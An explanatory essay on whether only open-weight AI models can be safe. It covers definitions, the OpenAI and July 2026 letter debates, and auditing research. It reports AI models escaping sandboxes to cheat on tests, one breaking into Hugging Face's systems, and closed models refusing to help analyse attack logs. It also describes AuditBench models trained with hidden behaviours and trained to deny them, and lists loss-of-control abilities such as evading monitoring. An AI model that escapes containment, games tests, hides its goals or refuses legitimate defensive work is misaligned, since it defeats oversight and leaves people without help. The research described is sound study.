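# Open-source AI and existential risk: can only open models be safe?

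## What do "open", "safe" and "existential risk" mean here?

Open-source AI is artificial intelligence that its developer publishes for anyone to use, study, change and share. The practice comes from software, where programmers have shared source code this way for decades. It became contentious with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some people think a language model can be safe only if anyone can download, inspect and alter it. Others say that publishing a powerful model makes catastrophe more likely, because nobody can take it back. The two sides often mean different things by "open" and "safe", which makes it hard to see where they disagree.

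### What a download contains

A language model takes in text and predicts what should come next, one fragment at a time. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers work through an enormous body of text, compare the model's predictions with what actually follows, and adjust the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Further training steers the model toward answers that people rate highly. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

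A model's weights cost much more to produce than the code that runs it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that other developers can easily write their own code, but puts the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million in 2023 and projects that it will reach billions. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending for free.

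Customers of a closed model don't get its weights. They send text to the developer's servers and receive an answer, and the developer can log or filter the exchange, close the account or retire the model. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run it without permission, where no one else sees the questions. This is useful both to a hospital that may not send patient records elsewhere and to a criminal. Hardware is a real obstacle for the largest models. At one byte per weight, K3.1 Pro would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the working memory of a home computer.

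Holding the weights also lets researchers study a model's internal activity to try to work out what it is computing and why, which is called interpretability research. Some of this work needs direct access to the weights, which the usual service does not give, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide that the Chinese safety group Concordia AI wrote with the model developer Z.AI.

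Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples, and it costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. A university might use it to help a model handle a language that the big companies neglect, and someone else might use it to remove the model's trained refusals. Some closed services also offer fine-tuning, but the owner can read the examples first and turn the customer away, while nobody checks what is done on a private machine. Seger and colleagues thought the knowledge from one graduate course in machine learning would be enough to fine-tune a model, though experience helps when the training goes wrong.

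Finally, people can copy the file and share it. A developer can therefore release a closed model later, but it cannot undo an open release. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it, and anyone exploiting the flaw has a reason to keep the old one.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on a large number of answers from another, without needing to download the other model. The new model has its own weights and will not match the original exactly, but it can gain much of the original's ability. Paying customers of a closed service can collect answers this way, so keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect its abilities from being copied. Developers of open models worry about distillation too. Meta let people download its Llama 2 model in 2023, but the licence forbade them to train other language models on its outputs.

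### From a paid service to full release

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides it into six levels. From most closed to most open, they are a system kept inside the company, staged release, a hosted product such as a chat page, an interface that other programs can use (an API), downloadable weights, and publication of everything. Four positions on this scale matter most for the argument about catastrophe.

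The American company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anyone can use it, but only as a service. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that pass a check, such as those working on cybersecurity or biomedical research. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organisations therefore get fewer restrictions, but not the weights, which stay with Anthropic.

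A developer can also give the weights themselves to vetted people, but this has a poor record. Meta offered the first LLaMA model to researchers case by case in 2023, and the weights were on the public internet a week later. Solaiman calls such gating an unreliable technical barrier, though she thinks it still slows the spread.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is on the next step. Moonshot AI launched it as a service on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. By 5 November they were on Hugging Face, the main site where developers post models. Less than two weeks after the launch, Moonshot could no longer switch the model off.

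Models like Olmicro are at the most open end of the range. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released this set of five models on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, they come with the training code, the evaluations, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The largest has only 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as K3.1 Pro. Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has up to 32 billion weights and comes with its full training data and training logs, as one of its builders explained in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*.

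Only the last of these steps is open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer with no right to share the data may keep it private but must describe it fully. Some people find even this too lax. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on the OSI's forum about a draft of the definition, argues that nobody can trust a model from an unknown developer without seeing what went into it.

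Most models labelled open source fall far short of the definition. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* calls them "open weights" models, whose makers keep the data and the training process private. Developers may legitimately do this to protect a competitive advantage or privacy, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) in *Beyond the Binary*. Solaiman adds intellectual property and the fear that training code would itself be useful to bad actors. Licences can also fall short of the definition. Llama 2's licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and the OSI objected when Meta called the model open source.

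The distinction between publishing only a model's weights and also publishing its training materials matters for safety because outsiders can use those materials to investigate the model's behaviour. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used Ai2's published training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. This would not have been possible with the weights alone. But the weights are enough to create the danger that critics of release worry about. A developer that publishes only weights therefore takes on most of the risk of openness while giving outsiders only part of what they need to check its work. The most powerful downloadable models are released this way.

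### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a model safe may mean that it does what its developer or user wants, without cheating, deceiving them or taking actions that nobody asked for. They may instead mean that it is hard to misuse, or that the world is safer with the model than without it.

Kimi K3.1 Pro passes one of these tests and fails another on the same result. Moonshot tested how well the model could exploit real software flaws, and the released version solved 81% of the tasks, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The model behaved as intended, since the testers asked for working attacks and got them, but the same ability makes it less safe from misuse. Anyone with the weights can make the same request, and can train the model to comply if it refuses.

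Kimi K3 had the opposite problem in August 2026, when it escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment for testing) and went online to find the answers to the test it was taking. Its testers had not wanted this, but no one with bad intentions was involved, so better protection against criminals would not have prevented it.

The third meaning requires comparing the danger before and after a release. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training; a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks. Its stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. If so, K3.1 Pro gave attackers little on this measure that they could not already download, and its marginal risk (the danger a release adds to what is already available) was much smaller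 than the 81% suggests.

Companies with closed models also use "safe" loosely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier version, described Fable 5 as a model the company had made "safe for general use" by adding safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a less capable model. Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. "Safe" here applies to the model together with the service around it, not to the weights alone. An open-weight developer can't rely on such a service once the weights are public.

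Safety in the third sense can change while the model stays the same. Seger and colleagues recommend holding back some highly capable models "at least initially", because they may become safe to publish once society is better prepared. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would make an old model less dangerous.

People arguing about openness often answer a point about one meaning of "safe" with a point about another. For example, one person may say that outsiders can inspect an open model, which is mainly relevant to whether it behaves as intended, and another may reply that nobody can recall it, which is mainly relevant to misuse. Someone who fears a world run by two or three AI companies is thinking of the third meaning, and might accept a good deal of misuse to avoid that.

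### What counts as existential

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of the definition covers futures in which people survive but never recover, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term, which he defined in 2002.

"Existential" is a much higher bar than "catastrophic" or "extreme", words that policy papers use more often. Seger and colleagues write about extreme risks, and cite a benchmark of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack on that scale would be among the worst crimes in history, but humanity has recovered from worse disasters. Evidence that a model could help cause such an attack is therefore relevant to existential risk, but showing that the model poses an existential risk takes a further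 argument.

AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by three routes. The first is misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to do harm; the case that worries researchers most is an engineered pandemic. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes in ways that people can no longer stop, even if nobody intends harm. In 2023, Seger and colleagues listed abilities that would make this possible, including evading monitoring, acquiring money and computing power without consent, and copying the model's own weights outside the developer's control, but called these more speculative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats loss of control as a research priority alongside the misuse of open-weight models, and reports that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work.

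The remaining route is concentration of power, in which a few companies, people or states use their control of AI to gain lasting dominance. The risk is existential if the group gets so far ahead that no election, court, rival or revolt could remove it. High prices and a market with four sellers don't meet that standard, because voters and regulators can fix them. The routes can overlap, such as when a coup that misuses AI leads to concentration of power.

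The question is hard because releasing a model pushes the three risks in different directions. Solaiman describes the central tension as one between sharing power through openness and limiting harm through closedness. It is disputed whether release raises or lowers the risk of loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks that open weights make worse, saying there is no substantial evidence that open weights increase it.

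Many of AI's harms fall outside the definition of existential risk. Language and image models already help people run scams with cloned voices, fake interviews with politicians and make sexual images of children. They also reproduce prejudice and leak private information, and building them uses a lot of electricity and badly paid labour. Open models contribute to several of these harms, partly because a user who runs a model at home can remove any mark that identifies its output as artificial. A government setting policy on open models has to consider all of these harms, though none of them threatens extinction. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since propaganda that helped to install a permanent dictatorship would fall within the definition.

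## Who says that only open models can be safe, and what exactly is the claim?

The bluntest version of the claim is a March 2023 post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In *We need to push the notion*, the user meghan_rain urged readers to call closed large language models (LLMs) an existential risk to humanity and to "equate 'safety' in LLMs to mean 'being open-source'". The target was OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which kept describing safety as its most important goal. If "safe" came to mean "open-source", meghan_rain reasoned, OpenAI would "be pushed into a corner". Other users gave the post 119 points.

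In the five-sentence post, meghan_rain proposed, for tactical reasons, that people use a word differently. The post gives no reason to think that publishing a model makes it less dangerous, and the arguments came from the people who replied.

In favor of openness, teucris pointed to cryptography, where designers publish their methods so that many experts can look for flaws, a check that no single company could provide. SuoDuanDao accepted that people would turn open models into weapons, but thought it safer for everyone to have the same weapons than for only a few to have them. And danaris argued that somebody would have unrestricted models anyway, and that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could not be trusted to be the only ones.

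Others disagreed. PaulHoule predicted that people who can modify a model will start by removing whatever stops it from doing dangerous things. Shindi worried that a published model has no off switch, so nobody could withdraw it if a dangerous ability were discovered years later. idopmstuff compared AI with nuclear weapons, arguing that deterrence works because the few governments that have them don't want to be destroyed, and would fail if anyone could have one. JohnFen doubted that reading a model's code would reveal much, since its behaviour comes mostly from its training.

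Only JohnFen's objection bears directly on the cryptography comparison. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights line by line, as an expert can read a published cipher.

Another commenter, chatmasta, thought the two camps feared different things. In chatmasta's view, people who mainly fear the power that AI gives to whoever controls it should want the technology to spread, while those who mainly fear the power of the AI itself have no choice but to support a world government that stamps out the research. Several people objected to being given only those two options, and tpoacher suggested that a government could regulate commercial closed models while encouraging open academic work.

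### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI was an inviting target because it had started out by promising openness. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. The announcement on OpenAI's page now says it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the promise was originally conditional on safety, and the sentence ended "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the press release with that ending on the day, and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quotes the same ending from OpenAI's website.

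The founders were less careful in interviews. Sam Altman, one of the two co-chairs, told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs in many hands would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI far stronger than everything else would be much more dangerous, with nothing to oppose it if it went wrong. SuoDuanDao made the same argument from equal arms on Hacker News seven years later.

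The blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) imagined a race between a careful developer, who wants years of testing before switching on a very powerful AI, and a careless one who wants to finish first. If the careful developer publishes each discovery while still testing, the careless one downloads it and switches the AI on. Openness therefore lets the least careful person in the world decide how fast AI development moves. Alexander said his argument depended on AI going from below human ability to far above it very quickly, and on such an AI being hard to control. He granted that OpenAI's plan made much more sense if AI improved slowly and stayed controllable.

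On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, emailed that essay to Elon Musk, the other co-chair. Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would "make sense to start being less open" as powerful AI came nearer. He said OpenAI's name meant only that everyone would benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine to keep the science private. For the time being he favoured sharing everything, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk had never understood its mission as a promise to open-source the most powerful AI. The email chain became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and is reprinted in Internal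 Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026).

In March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 without disclosing its training data, and The Verge asked Sutskever why the company had stopped sharing its research. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he answered, in a passage quoted on downes.ca. He said that open-sourcing AI was a bad idea if it was going to become extremely powerful. A month later an interviewer at Stanford asked him whether safety or money had driven the decision to close the models. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever concedes that safety was not the reason, because models were not yet capable enough, and says that the field was in a "competitive phase". He expected safety to become the obvious reason later.

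So the people on Hacker News who distrusted OpenAI's talk of safety had a point, at least about 2023. But keeping models closed for commercial reasons can still reduce the risk, so we can't tell from OpenAI's motives whether publishing GPT-4 would have been safer.

### The letter of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the news rattled investors and that policymakers in Washington began to talk about cracking down on Chinese AI. Reports then suggested that the government might ban Chinese models, which a White House official called "baseless speculation". Still, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions, and the White House science chief, Michael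 Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5.

Startups reacted first, with nearly 200 of them asking President Trump on 22 July for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. They were building products on cheap Chinese models, and one founder predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" without those models.

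The large companies followed on Friday. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter as first issued, has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, the French developer Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. The three leading American developers of closed models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not sign at first. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August. A day later, Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's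 behalf that he opposed a ban but doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities use advanced AI without paying top prices, increase competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask policymakers for shared datasets and testing tools, and for more computing power for researchers. They also ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft. The letter does not mention China or Moonshot.

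The signatories discuss safety in two of the ten paragraphs. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that criminals can break into or misuse closed models, which may also fail without any outsider noticing. If society depends on a handful of closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. When the weights are public, many researchers can examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories conclude that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

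This is a much smaller claim than meghan_rain's. The signatories wrote "may be" and "one of", and they objected to relying *solely* on closed models. They did not call closed models an existential risk or mention extinction or biological weapons, and their main worry about attackers was cybersecurity. They were also defending open-weight models, most of which are not open source in the strict sense. Huang wrote in his own post that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

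The cautious wording probably made the coalition possible. OpenAI, which meghan_rain had hoped to corner, could sign a letter praising openness and keep selling closed models, because the letter's requests are addressed to policymakers, not to the companies that signed.

The signatories also had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, was "not buying" the high-minded explanations. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models. Replit, a coding company that signed, builds on other developers' models and would like them to be cheaper. OpenAI may have worried about a government deciding which models a company can offer. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since cheap open models could reduce its profits. Because both sides have financial interests, those interests don't help much in deciding who is right about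 safety.

A few signatories soon made stronger statements. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". CrowdStrike (2026), a security company and founding partner, said the alliance's premise was that "securing the AI era requires open models", along with shared tools and a large community of defenders. CrowdStrike meant that defenders need open models among their tools, and it listed the leading commercial models among those tools too. Its statement doesn't imply that only open models can be safe, because defenders could need open models even if some closed models are also safe.

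### Four claims that sound alike

"Only open models can be safe" could mean at least four things, and each needs different support.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| **Definition:** "safe" means "open" | Nothing. It is a decision about how to use a word. |
| **Necessity:** no closed model can be safe | Outsiders must be able to verify that a model is safe, and only public release allows that. |
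| **Comparison:** a model is safer published than kept closed | Releasing that model removes more danger than it adds. |
| **Mixture:** a world with open and closed models is safer than a world with closed ones alone | The open models, taken together, remove more danger than they add. |

meghan_rain was proposing a definition of "safe". If the campaign had worked, everyone would now call a model safe if its developer had published it and unsafe otherwise. A model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would become "safe" the day it was published. People would still want to know whether publishing it had made a pandemic more likely, but they would need a word other than "safe" to ask about it.

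Philosophers call this move a persuasive definition, a term that Charles Stevenson introduced in 1938. The speaker changes what a word means but keeps its favorable connotation. Advocates of closed models can do it too. In the same Hacker News thread, xg15 complained of articles hinting that only closed, centrally hosted models are safe, because governments can regulate only those. If each side uses its own definition of "safe", each is right under that definition, but neither has learned anything about what happens when a developer releases a model. Redefining the word might not have worked as a tactic either. fauxpause_ asked of OpenAI, "Why would they care?", and the company could have said "secure" or "responsible" instead.

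### Does safety require openness?

The necessity claim is the most natural reading of the slogan, and it depends on two premises. The first is that outsiders must be able to verify safety, which is reasonable if it means they must do so before trusting a model. A closed model might be harmless even if nobody outside the company has checked. But the company has an obvious reason to be optimistic, and it would be reckless to take its word when the possible harm is extinction. In reply to commenters who worried about removable limits, seydor asked how anyone knows that a closed model has limits at all.

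The other premise, that only public release allows outsiders to check, is much harder to defend. A developer could let independent inspectors study the weights on its own computers without giving them a copy. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model in tiers, and only once there is credible evidence that they can control its risks. That plan makes sense only if someone can gather the evidence before the public has the weights.

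A supporter of the necessity claim can reply that the company chooses the inspectors and decides what they see, and that a dozen inspectors will miss things that thousands of strangers would find. Those are good reasons to think private inspection is worse than public inspection, but the word "only" requires showing that private inspection can't work. A law could also take the choice of inspectors away from the company.

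Publishing the weights may not be enough either. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI argues that open weights let people run a model, but that they need real open source to judge whether they can trust it, as Stanford HAI reports. If he is right, the necessity claim rules out Kimi K3 along with Claude, and leaves only models like Ai2's Olmo, whose training data is public. Few of the companies that signed the July letter would accept that. PurpleRamen also pointed out in 2023 that most people use models on somebody else's servers, and can't check that those servers are running the published model.

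Even if both premises hold, the conclusion that developers should publish their models needs a further premise, that release removes more danger than it adds. Openness could be necessary for safety without being sufficient. Critics of release think that publishing a very powerful model is dangerous in itself. If they are right, and only open models can be safe, then no very powerful model is safe, and the sensible conclusion would be not to build one.

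### Is a given model safer in public?

The comparison claim is only that further premise. Testing it requires comparing the same model with its weights published and with them withheld. Ai2's small Olmicro models are surely less dangerous than Claude Fable 5.2, but that is because they are much less capable, so we can't infer from it what would happen if Anthropic published Fable's weights.

In a July 2026 Hacker News exchange, adahn objected that releasing the weights ends monitoring, recall and dependable safeguards. marcus_holmes replied that the owners of a closed model can do anything with it that a criminal can do with an open one, and that nobody can stop them. adahn answered that there are only a few owners and that governments can keep them in check. marcus_holmes trusted the government no more than the companies, and pointed out that parts of the United States still lack drinkable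 tap water.

Their disagreement is partly factual. A few powerful owners, supervised to varying degrees, might do great harm, and so might the worst of perhaps millions of unsupervised strangers. Both dangers can be estimated, though only roughly, and the estimates could differ from one model or government to another.

The programmer antirez, who thinks AI could cause human extinction, concludes that open weights are the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading company, while its staff are testing a new model and before anyone has considered releasing it. He also says that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, which one employee with bad intentions could leak. If he is right, keeping a model closed protects people less than it seems to, and deliberately releasing it adds less danger. But he doesn't say that open weights make anyone safer,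 and he calls for an international safety organisation because he doesn't think any company should judge its own models.

The answer may also change as models improve. Sutskever told his Stanford audience that open-sourcing was "a great thing" for less capable models, but that beyond some level it would become "obviously irresponsible". His example was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory on its own, renting the space and hiring the technicians. If he was right, the claim that open models are safer could be true of 2023's models but false of 2030's. A decade of harmless releases would provide good evidence about the weaker models but very little about the stronger ones.

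### Is a mixed world safer?

The mixture claim is the easiest to defend, and the July letter mostly relies on it. It doesn't require outsiders to verify anything, and it could be true even if every open model were somewhat more dangerous than the same model kept closed. Open models might make up for this danger by giving defenders tools they control, or by limiting the power of the leading companies. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) focuses mainly on the second of these, warning that insiders with full access would have an advantage over everyone else.

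An incident from the month of the letter shows how easily people confuse the mixture claim with the comparison. While trying to cheat on a test, OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, the leading closed models refused on security grounds to help, so the company used open models that it could run itself. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* presents this as the reverse of what some leading labs say, which is that open models are the danger and closed models protect against it.

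The incident does show that keeping weights secret doesn't stop a model from attacking people, and that having an open model available was useful. Both points support having some open models, but they don't suggest that the OpenAI models would have been safer if anyone could have downloaded them. If the weights had been public, other people could have run the same models, and OpenAI could not have shut those copies down.

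The mixture claim is easy to defend partly because it doesn't specify which models should be open or how soon. Developers could satisfy it by publishing only models that were a year out of date, or by publishing their strongest models on the day they finished them. The second policy carries much more risk, and Huang is calling for something close to it when he asks for *frontier* open models. A person could accept everything in the letter's two paragraphs on safety and still think a particular model should stay closed.

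The claim also compares the present with a world that has only closed models, which was no longer possible when the signatories wrote. By then, people around the world could download Kimi K3 for free, and no American law could take those copies back. Developers and governments could still decide whether to release the next, stronger model openly, but a general argument for having some open models doesn't settle whether they should.

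## Does access to the weights help outsiders make models safer?

The July letter argues that when outsiders can inspect a model, more examiners find more faults, somebody repairs them, and users can check the result instead of trusting the developer. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes a similar case about security. It describes open systems as "open to scrutiny by anyone and easier to evaluate", and says that only a closed developer's own staff examine the inner workings of its models.

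Supporters often add that open-source software and modern ciphers earned trust in this way. The comparison holds for only some faults in a language model.

### Code, ciphers and weights

A programmer can read source code, find the line that fails to check a password, and show it to anyone. But publishing the code doesn't guarantee that anyone will look. The Heartbleed bug was in the public code of OpenSSL, which much of the web used for encryption, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Once they looked in the right place, though, they could see what was wrong.

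An examiner has to run a model and either study its answers or measure its internal activity while it produces them, because the weights contain no readable lines like those in source code. Publishing the weights therefore attracts more people who test the model than people who read the weights, and some of the tests need only a paid account. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this outside testing because auditors can easily repeat their questions and the answers show how the system would behave in practice.

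Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. With the weights, auditors can attack the model more strongly, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results, which publishing the weights does not provide. These materials help auditors scrutinise how the developer built the model and decide what to test.

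The comparison with ciphers is also weak because a model has no secret key. Designers of a cipher publish the method, but each user keeps a key secret. An attacker who knows the method still can't read the messages, so publishing it does defenders very little harm. Publishing a model's weights for inspectors makes them available to criminals too. Cryptographers also have precise definitions of what it means to break a cipher, so years of failed attacks are good evidence that it is strong. Nobody has a comparable definition for a general-purpose language model, so even if many testers find nothing wrong, they may all have asked the wrong questions.

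Models are also harder to repair than open-source software. Someone who finds a bug in open-source software can often write the patch, and users install it because the bug endangers them. To repair a model, a developer usually has to train it further, then work out whether the fault is gone or has only stopped showing up in tests.

Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) complains that when outsiders report ways around a model's refusals, closed developers change something without documenting it. Ai2 likens these fixes to "band-aids" because each covers one narrow behaviour. More openness would help outsiders learn from the fixes. But a closed developer can at least apply a fix for every customer at once. OpenAI acknowledges that after it releases its open models, it can neither add protections nor revoke anyone's access.

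Whether users adopt a repaired model depends on whom the fault hurts. A hospital that learns its model gives worse advice about older patients will want the corrected version, while an attacker will prefer the old one. So the comparison with software works fairly well for faults that harm the user, but poorly for faults that let the user harm others.

Most people can't test a language model, just as most can't read source code, so they depend on others who can. With downloaded weights, two laboratories can run the same test on the same file a year apart and compare results, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model that outsiders have tested. Irene Solaiman, now Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

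### Open models as laboratory animals

The best evidence that open weights are valuable comes from general AI safety research, which uses models as experimental subjects. By 2023 some researchers argued that most of what outsiders had learned about making language models behave came from examining the internals of open ones, including OpenAI's early GPT-2 and Meta's Llama. People can build products on a paid service, they pointed out, but can hardly do interpretability research without access to a model's internals. They concluded that closing every model would slow safety research more than AI progress. Some of them supported open releases only as long as open models stayed well behind the best closed ones.

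In more recent studies, researchers deliberately train a fault into an open model and test which methods can find it. They call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice used in medical research. Because they know what the fault is, they can measure how well each method works.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit to the behaviour. They made one model for each combination of behaviour and training methods, 56 in total.

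The auditor was an AI, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
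| Giving the model raw text to continue, with a helper AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to push it toward honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Without the helper AI, these three tools did no better than chat. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but made almost no difference with models that had learned from conversations.

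This counts against the claim that outsiders must see inside a model to find its faults. Holding the weights would still have been useful, because the three best tools need more control than a chat page offers. Anyone who has downloaded a model has that control, while customers of a closed model have it only if the company allows it. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the auditor sometimes ignored or misread the right clue after a tool had found it, so a human expert might get more out of the internal tools than Haiku did.

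The success rates are also a reason to doubt that publishing the weights is a good way to verify safety. The best tool failed in 42% of runs, even though the auditor had ten guesses and the researchers had planted the faults. Its advantage was modest on the models trained on conversations, and mostly disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

The same experiment shows how a repair can go wrong. Training the models not to confess made them confess much less, but their behavior stayed the same. The researchers did this on purpose, but a developer who keeps training a model until it passes a public test could do it by accident.

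A newer study, *How to train your model organism* (2026), suggests that a bias is much harder to find when a model acts on it without writing about it. An AI auditor looked for biases about race, gender or age that researchers had planted in clinical models. It found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. The researchers also measured how often each model openly used its bias in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This rate correlated closely (0.79) with the auditor's success at finding the bias by questioning the model.

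Most of the people who built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They could have planted the behaviours in Claude, but sharing the models would then have meant publishing Claude's weights. They started from Llama instead, so they could release everything for other researchers to use. Open weights clearly helped safety research here, and Anthropic benefited even though it sells closed models.

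But a model from 2024 was good enough for the researchers, so their work is a reason to publish some capable models and a much weaker reason to publish the most powerful ones. The main doubt is whether methods that work on Llama will also work on a far more capable model, which people can test only with access to that model. Experiments on Llama also can't reveal whether Claude Fable 5.2 has a hidden goal, which requires examining Fable itself.

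### Inspectors inside the companies

The necessity claim (that no closed model can be safe) assumes that outsiders can examine a model only if the company publishes the weights. This was already untrue by the time of the July letter. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models during those months. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought.

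The companies promised outsiders more access after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that six METR staff now have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to study the unpublished material and tell the public what they conclude.

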